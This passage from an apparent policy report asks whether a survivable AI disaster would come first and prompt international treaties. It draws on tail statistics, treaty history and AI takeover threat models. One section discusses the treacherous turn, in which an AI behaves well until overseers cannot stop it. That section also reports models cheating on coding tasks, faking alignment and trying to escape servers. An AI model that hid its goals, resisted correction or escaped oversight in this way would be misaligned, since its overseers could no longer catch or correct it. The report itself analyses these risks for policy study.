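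Measured values of k are mostly about 0.5 or higher. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) fitted power laws to the deadliest events in several databases. The results correspond to a k of 0.54 to 0.64 for armed conflicts and 0.48 for disasters since 1900. (The published exponents are higher by one because they describe the number of events of each size, not the number that exceed it.) *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) puts k for pandemics clearly below 1, which means that the average of past pandemics is a poor guide to the next. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) found that curves with thinner tails fit the same kind of data equally well. If that is right, very large epidemics are probably rarer than a power law implies.

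The result is more sensitive to the lower limit. The table gives the chance that a disaster past the lower limit stays below one million deaths.

| Lower limit of the band | k = 0.8 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 99.6% | 97% | 87% |
| 10,000 deaths | 97% | 90% | 75% |
| 100,000 deaths | 84% | 68% | 50% |

Heavy tails alone are therefore not enough to reject the hope. If governments respond to a disaster with a thousand deaths, they will very probably face a survivable disaster of at least that size before an unsurvivable one. If they ignore everything below 100,000 deaths, the probability falls to between one half and five sixths.

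What counts as one disaster also matters. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports exponents that correspond to a k of about 1.5 for single attacks and battles within a war, but only 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars. A series of linked AI attacks would be more like a war than a battle, so its total toll could be much larger than one would expect from the first attack.

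Large disasters dominate the expected harm even when they are unlikely. If k is 0.5 and the same law holds up to the world's population, disasters that kill more than one million people would make up about 3 per cent of disasters and about 99 per cent of expected deaths. A funder who wants to save the most lives could accept that the first disaster will probably be moderate and still spend most of the money on preventing larger ones.

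This arithmetic treats the size of a disaster as a matter of chance, but an AI system, unlike an earthquake, might wait until people are less prepared before causing one.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the "treacherous turn". In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, but strikes without warning once it is strong enough. If its goals conflict with its operators' goals, open misbehaviour will lead them to retrain it or switch it off, so it does better to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Meanwhile, its developers see each version behave better than the last and conclude that smarter systems are safer.

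Bostrom adds that the system need not be plotting from the start. A system built to make its sponsor happy might do so for years through good work and pleasant conversation, until it could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of his brain.

Ordinary training could encourage the same behaviour, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures*, published on the blog Cold Takes. She imagines a system called Alex that understands how its developers train it and what they reward. Because people make systematic mistakes when they judge its work, Alex sometimes earns more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. As long as humans remain in control, Alex gets the most reward by always appearing safe while sometimes secretly manipulating them.

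In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith expects some early warnings, because weak systems are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them. But he expects warnings to become rarer as systems improve, even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem, because more capable systems can better predict what people will notice. The period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never happen, even if AI in general improves gradually, because a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand why it should avoid getting caught.

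Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." The term refers to systems far more capable than people. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to that level does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They accept that a clear disaster may come first, but think it would almost have to come from a much weaker AI, and they advise against "praying for a minor catastrophe."

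The chance that the first serious disaster is moderate depends heavily on this argument. Let s be the chance that the disaster comes from a system that has waited until it can win. If all other disasters follow the power law with k at 0.5, the chance that the first one is moderate is (1 − s) × 97 per cent, which is 87 per cent if s is a tenth and 48 per cent if s is a half. Changing k from 0.5 to 0.3 would lower either figure by less than ten percentage points. Supporters and critics should therefore argue about s, which data on past wars and epidemics cannot settle.

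Good behaviour cannot settle whether a system is safe either, because an unsafe system that is waiting to act behaves like a safe one. Suppose people initially think a system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe and showing it, and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and hiding it. If it then behaves well, the chance that it is safe rises to 86 per cent, and the chance that it is unsafe and hiding it rises to 14 per cent. More tests of the same kind would not lower that 14 per cent, because a system that hides perfectly passes them all. Lowering it would need a different kind of evidence, such as a way to read a system's goals from its internal workings.

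### Whether AI systems fail together

An impatient AI system might still expose a patient one, as long as AI systems differ enough. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger, who now works on safety at Anthropic, argued that they probably won't differ that much. He reasoned that training a leading system costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies, and most other organisations will pay to use it instead of training their own. He expected rivals who do train their own to copy a recipe that already works, because a failed attempt is so expensive. He also expected developers to use older systems to build newer ones, which may pass on the older systems' faults.

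On this view, the leading systems are likely to be either all safe or all unsafe in much the same way. If they are unsafe, they can easily cooperate and wait until they can all act at once, leaving people no way to recover.

Suppose 1,000 AI systems each have a 1 per cent chance of turning on their operators this year. If the systems are independent, about ten will do so while the rest keep working, and the chance of at least one early failure is over 99.9 per cent. If they are exact copies that always act alike, there is a 99 per cent chance that none turn and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 turn at once. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but only independent systems produce the small, visible failures that the hope depends on.

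Many copies of the same software can fail at once without anyone planning it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at nearly the same time. Hospitals, airlines and banks lost service, and most recovered within days. An accident of this kind could easily be a moderate disaster.

Critics on the forum where Hubinger published his argument disagreed that similar designs would produce similar goals. Companies adapt the same basic model to very different jobs, and the later training might give the copies different goals. People are also very much alike, yet they often fail to cooperate. One critic listed five ways in which people might still get a warning:

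- a system too crude to have plans does something alarming
- a system with bad goals tries to deceive people and fails
- a system expects its developers to replace it, and gambles on a plan that will probably fail
- a researcher demonstrates the danger convincingly
- another AI system exposes it

The critic thought that similarity would make only the last of these less likely. Hubinger replied that it would also make the second and third less likely, because a coordinated plan is harder to bungle and a system has less reason to gamble if its replacement is likely to have the same goals. He accepted that similarity makes little difference to whether developers discover a deceptive system in the laboratory, but he distinguished studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory from having Chernobyl as an example. In this report's terms, a laboratory discovery would be a warning shot but not an AI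 Chernobyl.

The current market partly fits both pictures. A few companies supply most of the leading models, and each runs vast numbers of copies of its models, but the companies compete and their customers adapt the models in different ways. A disaster in which all of one company's systems fail together seems more plausible than one in which every company's systems do.

### Uneven abilities, gradual progress and early failures

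One reply from supporters of the hope to the treacherous turn is that AI abilities are uneven. A system may write excellent code and still misjudge how a bank, a police force or a rival company will react, so it might overestimate its chances and try something that fails. Another is that developers retrain and replace their models often, so a system that expects to lose its goals at the next update has a reason to act before it is ready.

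Another reply is that weak systems already misbehave and get caught. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list cases in which AI models cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their trainers' aims, or tried to escape from a server in a test. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Bostrom's patient system would have avoided all of this. Users of today's language models can also object that the models mostly do what users want and show little sign of waiting for a chance to strike.

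The way developers respond to small AI failures may hide later ones without making them less likely. Carlsmith argues that penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI failures with the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts in the American spacecraft Apollo 1. Engineers understood every component of the craft, so they could trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line and redesign the craft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

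The third reply is that progress will be gradual. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if AI improves slowly and the danger is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and will hopefully stop building systems that keep failing. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that failures will grow in severity, from stolen money to seized infrastructure, while people still manage to contain them. Much as in the AI Chernobyl hope, a frightening enough failure might then lead to recalls, new laws, international agreements or even a global ban on some systems.

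But gradual progress in AI may not lead to disasters that grow gradually in severity. If AI systems learn to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would succeed before they are able to take over, their first serious attempt may succeed, even if all three abilities improve slowly. Similarly, a ship's crew planning a mutiny will usually hide it until they have enough support to win, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has built up for months. The analogy is imperfect, because crews sometimes move too early and because mutineers begin with adult skills, while AI systems are learning theirs under observation.

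The same critic of Hubinger's argument gave rough odds for different kinds of warning, assuming that there is no sudden jump in ability and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems capable of each kind of harm do a significant amount of work. The critic gave a 95 per cent chance of an incident with some real damage, 90 per cent for one comparable to a crime, 60 per cent for one with heavy damage that would be major news, and 20 per cent for an AI trying to take over the world and failing. These are one person's guesses, but even this critic, who was optimistic about warnings, thought the most convincing kind was unlikely.

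Progress may also stop being gradual. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation could arrive faster than the last, a process called an intelligence explosion. Several people in the industry think this deserves planning, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), seems to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, judging by the title of its November 2026 update. Carlsmith calls such scenarios a very open question, but he agrees that faster progress would leave less time between the first clear failure and a system too capable to correct. A moderate disaster could then happen first and still come too late to help.

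### When an attacker chooses the scale

People who misuse AI do not need to wait until they can defeat humanity, so the treacherous turn does not apply to them. A disaster caused by misuse may also come first. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Russell told AFP in September 2026 that he thought the risk from human misuse was higher "in the next year or two" than the risk from AI acting on its own. In the same interview he said, this time as his own opinion, that it might take a Chernobyl-scale disaster to get governments to act.

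An attacker also chooses how much harm to aim for. Criminals who lock a hospital's computers want a ransom, so they need a victim who can still pay. A government that attacks a rival's power grid usually wants to avoid a war. These motives tend to keep attacks small, perhaps too small to count as even a moderate disaster. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible has the opposite motive, and AI could matter most by giving such a group skills it lacks.

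The record of terrorism is fairly reassuring about scale, because deaths from terrorism have a much thinner tail than deaths from wars. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite an earlier estimate for attacks between 1968 and 2005 that corresponds to a k of 1.4 to 1.5. Very large attacks are still possible. One model in Clauset and Woodard's *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) gave a 30 per cent chance, with an interval from 20 to 41 per cent, that the record since 1968 would include an attack at least as deadly as that of 11 September 2001.

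That record mostly reflects guns and bombs, which kill people near the attacker. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after its release, so an engineered epidemic might behave more like past epidemics than past terrorism. For an event that has killed 1,000 people, the chance of passing one million is about 1 in 32,000 if k is 1.5 and 1 in 32 if k is 0.5. If AI helps terrorists move from explosives to pathogens, an attack that has killed 1,000 people could therefore be about a thousand times more likely to go on to kill more than a million. This calculation is crude because there is no record of engineered pandemics to fit, but it shows why a disaster caused by misuse would not necessarily be moderate.

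Attackers can also misjudge the scale of their attacks. In 2017 Russian military hackers aimed malware called NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and caused damage that American officials put at about $10 billion. An attacker who made the same mistake with a pathogen could kill people in their own country.

### Disasters that leave people alive but governments unable to act

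Deaths are a convenient but incomplete measure of severity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes recoverable catastrophe from three irreversible outcomes: the collapse of civilisation, the permanent loss of human control over the future, and extinction. The loss of control, which the paper calls permanent disempowerment, need not begin with a sudden disaster or kill many people.

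An AI system that copied itself onto computers all over the world might kill nobody at first. But Carlsmith notes that if it made enough backups, people might be able to remove it only by taking an extreme step such as shutting down the internet. Such an event would fall below the band in deaths but might be far above it in its consequences.

A treaty also depends on things that a disaster can damage without killing many people. Governments need secure communications, reliable evidence of what happened, officials with time to negotiate, and enough public trust to ratify what they sign. An attack could disable their communications, and a flood of convincing forgeries could make the evidence unreliable. Carlsmith lists sowing confusion and mistrust among the ways an AI system might weaken the institutions that could resist it. A severe pandemic could occupy governments for years while AI companies,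 whose staff can mostly work from home, kept developing their systems. After the WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic, governments took 20 months to agree to negotiate an accord on future ones, even with their institutions intact.

A more accurate upper limit for a moderate disaster would therefore be the point at which the main powers can no longer negotiate and enforce agreements. A pandemic might have to kill many millions of people to reach that point, while an attack on governments' communication systems, or a takeover of a major government by a small group with powerful AI, might reach it with very few deaths. Using this limit instead of a death toll probably makes the first disaster less likely to count as moderate, though there is no good data on how much less likely.

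### What each side has to assume

The hope survives this objection only if dangerous systems reveal themselves while people can still stop them. The systems must be willing to misbehave before they become good at deceiving people and judging their own chances of success. They must also differ enough that some fail before others, or developers must replace them often enough that some act too early. Attackers must be unable or unwilling to cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, and governments must take notice of disasters at the lower end of the band. AI progress must also be slow enough to leave some time between the first serious failure and the first one that people cannot correct.

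Critics who expect no moderate disaster must instead assume that AI systems will develop lasting goals that conflict with their operators' goals, and will become patient before any of them causes serious harm. They must also assume that those goals will carry over to copies and successors, so that none has much reason to strike early. Even then, critics would have to explain why no terrorist, criminal or accident caused a serious disaster first. The treacherous turn gives no reason to rule out such disasters, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on it.

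The critics' case is therefore much stronger against expecting a moderate loss of control than against expecting a moderate disaster of any kind. Governments will more likely than not survive the first serious AI disaster, because misuse and accidents with weaker systems can happen in more ways and require less to go wrong. But governments might learn little from such a disaster about systems that plan against their operators, and they might respond by trying to keep AI away from criminals.

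## What kind of disaster leads states to agree, and on what

Even if governments survive a disaster, they may reach no agreement, or one that does not address the larger danger. The outcome depends partly on who was hurt, how clear the cause was and which failure the disaster exposed.

### Two lists of conditions

The Option Space compared the responses to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, and found five conditions that seem to make an international agreement more likely:

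- a respected body already exists that can bring rival governments together and draft a treaty
- the evidence of what caused the event is clear
- the harm crosses borders, so several states have losses of their own
- the main powers' interests point the same way
- a technical or legal remedy is ready

Much of the groundwork for an ozone treaty was in place before scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985. The UN Environment Programme was already hosting talks on the ozone layer. The chemical industry had lobbied against regulation for ten years, but DuPont, a large maker of the chemicals responsible, had developed profitable substitutes and now stood to gain from limits. The Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, could therefore back a strong treaty without fighting industry.

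In 2026, campaigners who want an immediate halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans published a second list of conditions. They say a useful disaster has to be likely, and has to happen while there is still time to respond. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected, because people get used to gradual change and react less to what they already expected. The public has to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development instead of asking for better AI. A workable policy also has to be available, with well-placed people to argue for it.

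The lists share two conditions, a ready remedy and an identifiable cause, but they differ on what counts as identifying the cause. The Option Space looks for clear evidence, while for the campaigners it is enough that the public believes AI was responsible. Belief may be enough to move voters in one country, but rival states probably won't sign a treaty without evidence that both sides accept.

Otherwise the lists have little in common. The Option Space's conditions mostly describe the world before the disaster, while the campaigners' mostly describe the impression the disaster makes. The Option Space also counts any international agreement as a success, including the 1986 conventions. The campaigners count only a response that restrains AI development. An engineered epidemic could meet all five of The Option Space's conditions and lead to a treaty on vaccines, and the campaigners would still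 call the response a failure.

The evidence for both lists is weak. The Option Space chose its cases because they were well documented, often came up in debates about AI and differed in how much cooperation followed. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so four cases can't separate their effects. The conditions were also drawn from those cases, so the cases can't test them. The Option Space calls the result "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". Political alignment is especially hard to test, because often the only sign that states' interests were aligned is that they agreed.

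Some of the other disasters in this report offer a rough outside check on the list. Fukushima fits, because it lacked only harm across borders and political alignment, and no binding agreement between states followed. The Halabja gas attack fits badly. It killed people in only one country, yet a treaty was ready within five years, though talks on it had begun before the attack. Harm across borders is the condition with the best support. Four of the six disasters that did serious harm in several countries led to binding rules, compared with one of the other seven. If harm across borders made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

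The campaigners' list has even less evidence behind it, because they graded imagined events and did not test the list systematically against past ones. Two cyberattacks suggest that disruption of daily life attracts more attention than technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which drew little attention outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. Neither attack led to a treaty, however, and the ozone hole led to one without visibly hurting anyone. Visceral events seem to get more attention, but attention is only the first step towards an agreement.

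### Five imagined disasters

The next table applies both lists to five imagined events. The grades are rough judgements, and "partly" usually means the answer depends on details.

| | Blackout in several countries, caused by an AI agent | AI-assisted pathogen release | Market crash caused by AI trading | Clash between AI-run military systems | Chatbot-related harm in one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
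| Body to host talks | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Clear cause | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Powers' interests aligned | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Remedy ready | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early enough | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Visceral, sudden, unexpected | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Turns people against AI development | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
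| Likeliest agreement | Duty to report and help contain runaway agents | Checks on DNA orders, sharing of samples | Common trading safeguards, probably voluntary | Hotline and rules for encounters | None, only national laws |

Events like the one in the last column have already happened, and no international action followed. By August 2025, several people had suffered psychosis or killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots that flattered and agreed with them.

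A blackout has the best prospects of leading to an agreement. The Option Space describes a rogue AI system that shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week before people contain it. Every affected government would have suffered losses. Grid operators in each country would hold part of the evidence, so no single government or company could hide the cause for long, much as a Swedish power station exposed the Chernobyl accident. If no state had intended the attack, none would have to defend it. Governments could then agree to warn one another about runaway agents, and to help shut down the computers they run on, without agreeing on whether AI development should slow down.

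This depends heavily on the blackout being an accident. If investigators found that a state had released the agent as a weapon, governments would probably dispute the cause, and the powers' interests would diverge. Even after an accident, the lack of an institution would cause delays. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might work for those two countries, but other affected countries would need somewhere else to meet.

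A pathogen release could kill far more people and still be less likely to lead to an agreement about AI. Investigators would first have to establish that somebody had released the pathogen, and the dispute over Covid-19's origin suggests that this could take years or never be settled. They would then have to show that AI had made a difference, and they might not be able to tell from the pathogen's genes whether its designer had help from a model. An AI company's records might contain the proof, but the company may have deleted the conversations or have reason to conceal them. A careful attacker would also spread the questions over several accounts or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, leaving no company records.

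Even proof that AI had helped with a biological attack might not turn people against it, because governments would want AI's help in designing vaccines and tracking the disease. The World Health Organization could host talks, but they would probably be about laboratories, samples and medicines. Some companies that make DNA to order already check requests for dangerous sequences, so that measure would be ready. It would make another attack harder, but it would not limit the AI model that helped with the first.

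### Whether treaties address only the accident that prompted them

None of the agreements in the table would limit the development of more dangerous AI systems. Even if the first disaster is survivable, has a clear cause and quickly leads to a treaty, that treaty may leave such development unrestricted, because states tend to repair the gap that an accident exposed. A cyber accident might lead to a duty to notify other countries, while companies carry on building systems that could cause something much worse.

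Yudkowsky and Soares give the strongest version of this argument on the If Anyone Builds It website. They expect any clear disaster to come from a fairly weak AI system, and they warn that governments may blame its weakness. For example, if a terrorist tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards and helping with a bioweapon, AI companies could argue that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to see through it, and that the solution is a smarter model.

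Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious. They argue that even a small chance that such research had caused Covid-19 should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Yet in August 2025 they found that the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world. The comparison is imperfect because scientists still dispute whether a laboratory was involved.

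The 1986 conventions support the objection, but it needs one correction, because Chernobyl had exposed more than a failure to warn, and governments knew it. According to the IAEA's record of the special session, Belgium named three problems: countries had no organised way to exchange information, they cooperated too little on standards for contaminated food, and nuclear facilities needed common safety criteria. *Chernobyl Post-Mortem*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from that August, also described a "crying need" for the agency to pay more attention to reactor safety. States began with the least demanding of these problems, and made only the exchange of information a treaty duty that year.

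The notification convention still left a gap. It covers a wide range of activities, from reactors and waste stores to the radioactive power sources of spacecraft, but its text does not say who judges whether a release is serious enough to trigger the duty to warn. Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), takes it to be the state that has the accident, and in his view the convention creates obligations "for the willing only". After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union claimed that no harmful release had affected other countries. Pelzer concludes that if the convention had already been in force, the Soviet Union would probably have stayed silent and would have been within its rights.

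Pelzer's reading is open to dispute, and another state could take the matter to arbitration unless the silent state had opted out of arbitration. But the reading shows how a treaty written in response to one accident can still fail to cover a repeat of it. An AI treaty that required states to report "serious" incidents would have the same weakness if each state decided what was serious.

The 1914 convention on safety at sea is evidence against the objection. Thirteen countries negotiated it after the Titanic sank, and The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* describes rules that went well beyond warnings about ice. Inspectors had to examine ships during construction and regularly afterwards, and ships needed a certificate each year. Owners had to follow set routes, larger ships had to keep a continuous radio watch, and crews had to hold drills. Ships also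 had to have a lifeboat place for everyone on board at every moment of a voyage, according to a trade journal from April 1914 kept by Maritime History of the Great Lakes. This binding limit on a profitable technology could force companies to carry fewer passengers.

The convention's scope still stayed fairly close to the Titanic disaster. Its radio rule covered ocean-going vessels with fifty people on board, with some exemptions, a minister told the British parliament (Hansard, 1914). The convention also set different rules for ships whose construction had already begun. Only five of the thirteen countries ratified it, though the First World War probably explains much of that.

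The difference between ships and reactors may explain why governments regulated the technology itself in 1914 but not in 1986. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, a nuclear plant stays inside one country, whereas ships and aircraft move between countries and had long had binding international rules. A country whose citizens travel on foreign liners has a reason to care how those ships are built, and it can turn them away from its ports. Shipowners also have some interest in common rules, because a rule that binds only one country's fleet gives the others an advantage.

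AI resembles both shipping and nuclear power. Companies sell finished models across borders, so governments could set common conditions for letting models into their markets, as they did for ships. But companies train models in data centres that stay in one country, and governments guard those much as they guarded their reactors. If the comparison holds, a treaty on how companies may sell or use AI systems would be easier to reach than a treaty on which systems they may build, though the treaty on building matters more for preventing a loss of control.

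A 2026 essay, *Warning shots*, argues that past disasters are the wrong comparison for AI. Politicians could usually wait for an accident before acting because their own lives were not at risk, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war and would not focus on the details of a particular accident. The essay points out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before seeing any explode. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only on the details.

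The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because the talks failed over those details and both countries built thousands of weapons. Leaders can understand a danger to themselves and still fear a rival more. The argument also assumes that leaders already believe AI could kill everyone, and leaders who believe that may not need a disaster to make them agree.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion. They recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on far more powerful systems if people in several governments were ready to use the disaster to push for one. The response would then not have to fit the accident. But the Iraq war was the decision of one government with some allies, and it divided the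 others, whereas a treaty would need officials with the same plan in every government whose agreement mattered.

### Whether narrow treaties grow

Supporters of the Chernobyl hope can accept that the first treaty will be narrow and argue that governments can widen it later. A duty to report incidents would bring officials together and show them how often things go wrong, which might make limits easier to negotiate. The Option Space describes this pattern after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It calls the hotline and partial test ban of 1963 "scaffolding" for the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972.

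Ozone is the best example of the path that supporters need, from sharing information to restricting the product. In March 1985, two months before the ozone hole became public, governments adopted a convention that mainly committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information. The Montreal Protocol added limits on the chemicals themselves thirty months later. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end that use altogether.

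Agreement on nuclear safety came more slowly. A treaty on power plants followed the 1986 conventions in 1994, and another on radioactive waste came in 1997. Early supporters of the 1994 treaty wanted it to cover all types of nuclear installation and radioactive waste, but negotiators limited it to civil power plants on land. Meanwhile, the IAEA widened its emergency work without changing the treaties. Its emergency centre now deals with radiation incidents whatever their cause, including deliberate attacks.

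Governments replaced the 1914 maritime safety convention in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974 and have amended the 1974 version since, according to The National Archives. The sinking of the cruise ship Costa Concordia in 2012 led to new rules on safety signs. The convention now applies to 99 per cent of the world's shipping, but it mostly covers international voyages. Its main rules did not cover the Doña Paz, which was sailing between Philippine ports when it sank in the deadliest peacetime disaster at sea, more than seventy years after the first convention.

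The partial test ban suggests that an agreement can leave the hardest questions unresolved. It did not cover underground tests, and governments adopted a full ban only in 1996, which has still not entered into force.

These examples show that treaties can widen, but not how often they do. People remember treaties that grew and forget those that stayed small, which is the same selection problem as with disasters. Widening also usually had a separate cause. The ozone limits followed new science and new substitutes, the treaty on power plants followed the collapse of communism, and the rules for ships followed more shipwrecks. If AI treaties also grow only after further disasters, the reply is much weaker, because a later disaster may not be moderate.

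Researchers could get better evidence by listing every treaty that began with duties only to notify, consult or assist. They could then count how many led within ten years to limits on the dangerous activity itself, and how many of those needed another disaster first. If a high share led to limits without another disaster, that would support the reply. It would also help to know whether narrow treaties reduce the demand for stronger ones by making governments look as if they have acted.

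The wording of a first AI treaty would give an early sign of how easily its members could widen it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year, and a large enough majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every party without another round of ratification. The Centre for International Law's copy of the 1986 convention on notifying other states of nuclear accidents shows that it provides for no regular meetings. Amending it takes the votes of two-thirds of all parties, and an amendment binds only the states that separately accept it. If an AI treaty had similar rules, its members would have to start almost from the beginning each time they wanted to widen it.

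## How governments may respond instead of agreeing

Instead of negotiating after an AI disaster, governments may decide that a company had released a faulty product and have it repaired, punish the people they hold responsible, or conclude that AI is too powerful to leave to their rivals. Each response could seem reasonable to the officials who chose it, but would take attention away from a treaty while the policy window is open.

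### Patching the fault

Early in 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened to kill some users or report them to the police. Microsoft adjusted it several times, and Sydney became a joke that people set to music. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the independent AI writer Gwern Branwen treats this as a preview of later warnings. He argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." By definition nothing terrible happened, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a small bug that engineers have already fixed. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore only promising to do so once something convinces them.

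Branwen expects early warnings to look clumsy, because they will come from weak systems. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them, since nearly all children grow out of it, but nothing guarantees that AI systems will. He also notes that people draw opposite lessons from near misses: some conclude from the Cold War's false alarms that the world was lucky, while others conclude that the danger was exaggerated, because nobody has bombed a city with a nuclear weapon since 1945. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad followed.

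His argument is strong for harmless incidents, but he overstates it when he says there will be no warning shots. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended without a war, yet both governments saw it as a narrow escape and set up the hotline. An AI Chernobyl would also do real damage, so it would be harder to dismiss as a small bug.

However, people may not be able to tell from the damage that AI caused it. A campaigner for a pause in AI development has imagined an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce cost and suffering. News of the deaths comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, most of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some people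 ask whether doctors should have kept those patients alive. The campaigner concludes that an event works as a warning only if people already hold a view of AI that it would confirm, can recognise the event quickly, and know what to do next.

The campaigner's best evidence is a laboratory result. Many AI safety researchers had said they would want to stop if they saw a model deceive its developers about its goals. Anthropic then published an experiment in which a model did something close to this, and the experts disagreed about whether it was the behaviour they had feared. If people who had discussed this warning sign for years could not agree that they had seen it, ministers and voters probably would not agree either.

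AI is unusually hard to identify as the cause in the hospital story, because the deaths are scattered and each has an ordinary explanation. An agent that shut down several power grids at once would be much easier to identify. Even then, officials who accepted that AI was responsible might ask only for a better version of the same system.

### Blaming the people involved

Officials may also look for someone to punish. Punishment is often justified, since people do break rules, but it can leave the underlying danger in place. Chernobyl is an example. In August 1986 Soviet specialists told the IAEA that the operators had caused the explosion by breaking safety rules, and in July 1987 a court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and his deputy to ten years in a labour camp. The agency's safety advisers did not revise their account until 1992, when they put much more of the blame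 on the reactor's design. Blaming the operators suited the Soviet government, which was running more than a dozen reactors of the same type.

The search for culprits did not prevent the 1986 conventions, which did not depend on an agreed cause. A treaty on how companies train AI would be more vulnerable, because a government that blamed the disaster on a reckless engineer or a criminal customer would see little reason to limit the technology.

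After Covid-19, countries argued over who was to blame. Nate Soares compared AI with risky virus research in a 2022 essay. In early 2021 he had urged people who worry about such risks to press governments for sensible policies on dangerous biology, as a rehearsal for AI. A ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous looked comparatively easy because governments pay for much of the research, few scientists do it, no large industry depends on it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. By 2022, he wrote, campaigners had achieved almost nothing. He argued that if the pandemic could not lead to an easy rule, a warning shot would not lead to a much harder one for AI, where enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead.

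The disputed origin of Covid-19 weakens this argument, because governments may respond better to a disaster with a clear cause. Soares was also writing less than three years after the outbreak. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China and some other countries, and paused it in the United States until officials could write a new policy. The order was some progress but fell far short of an international ban, since one government acted alone, after five years, and partly against a country that many of its officials blamed for the pandemic.

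### Racing harder

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a metal sphere with a radio transmitter that harmed nobody. One American admiral dismissed it as a piece of iron that almost anyone could launch, but most Americans were more alarmed. They had known vaguely about Soviet progress in rocketry. Now a Soviet object was passing over their homes, and a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

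Within a year of Sputnik's launch in October 1957, Congress had created NASA and passed a law that put large sums into science education. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs suggested that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit entered into force on 10 October 1967, ten years after the launch.

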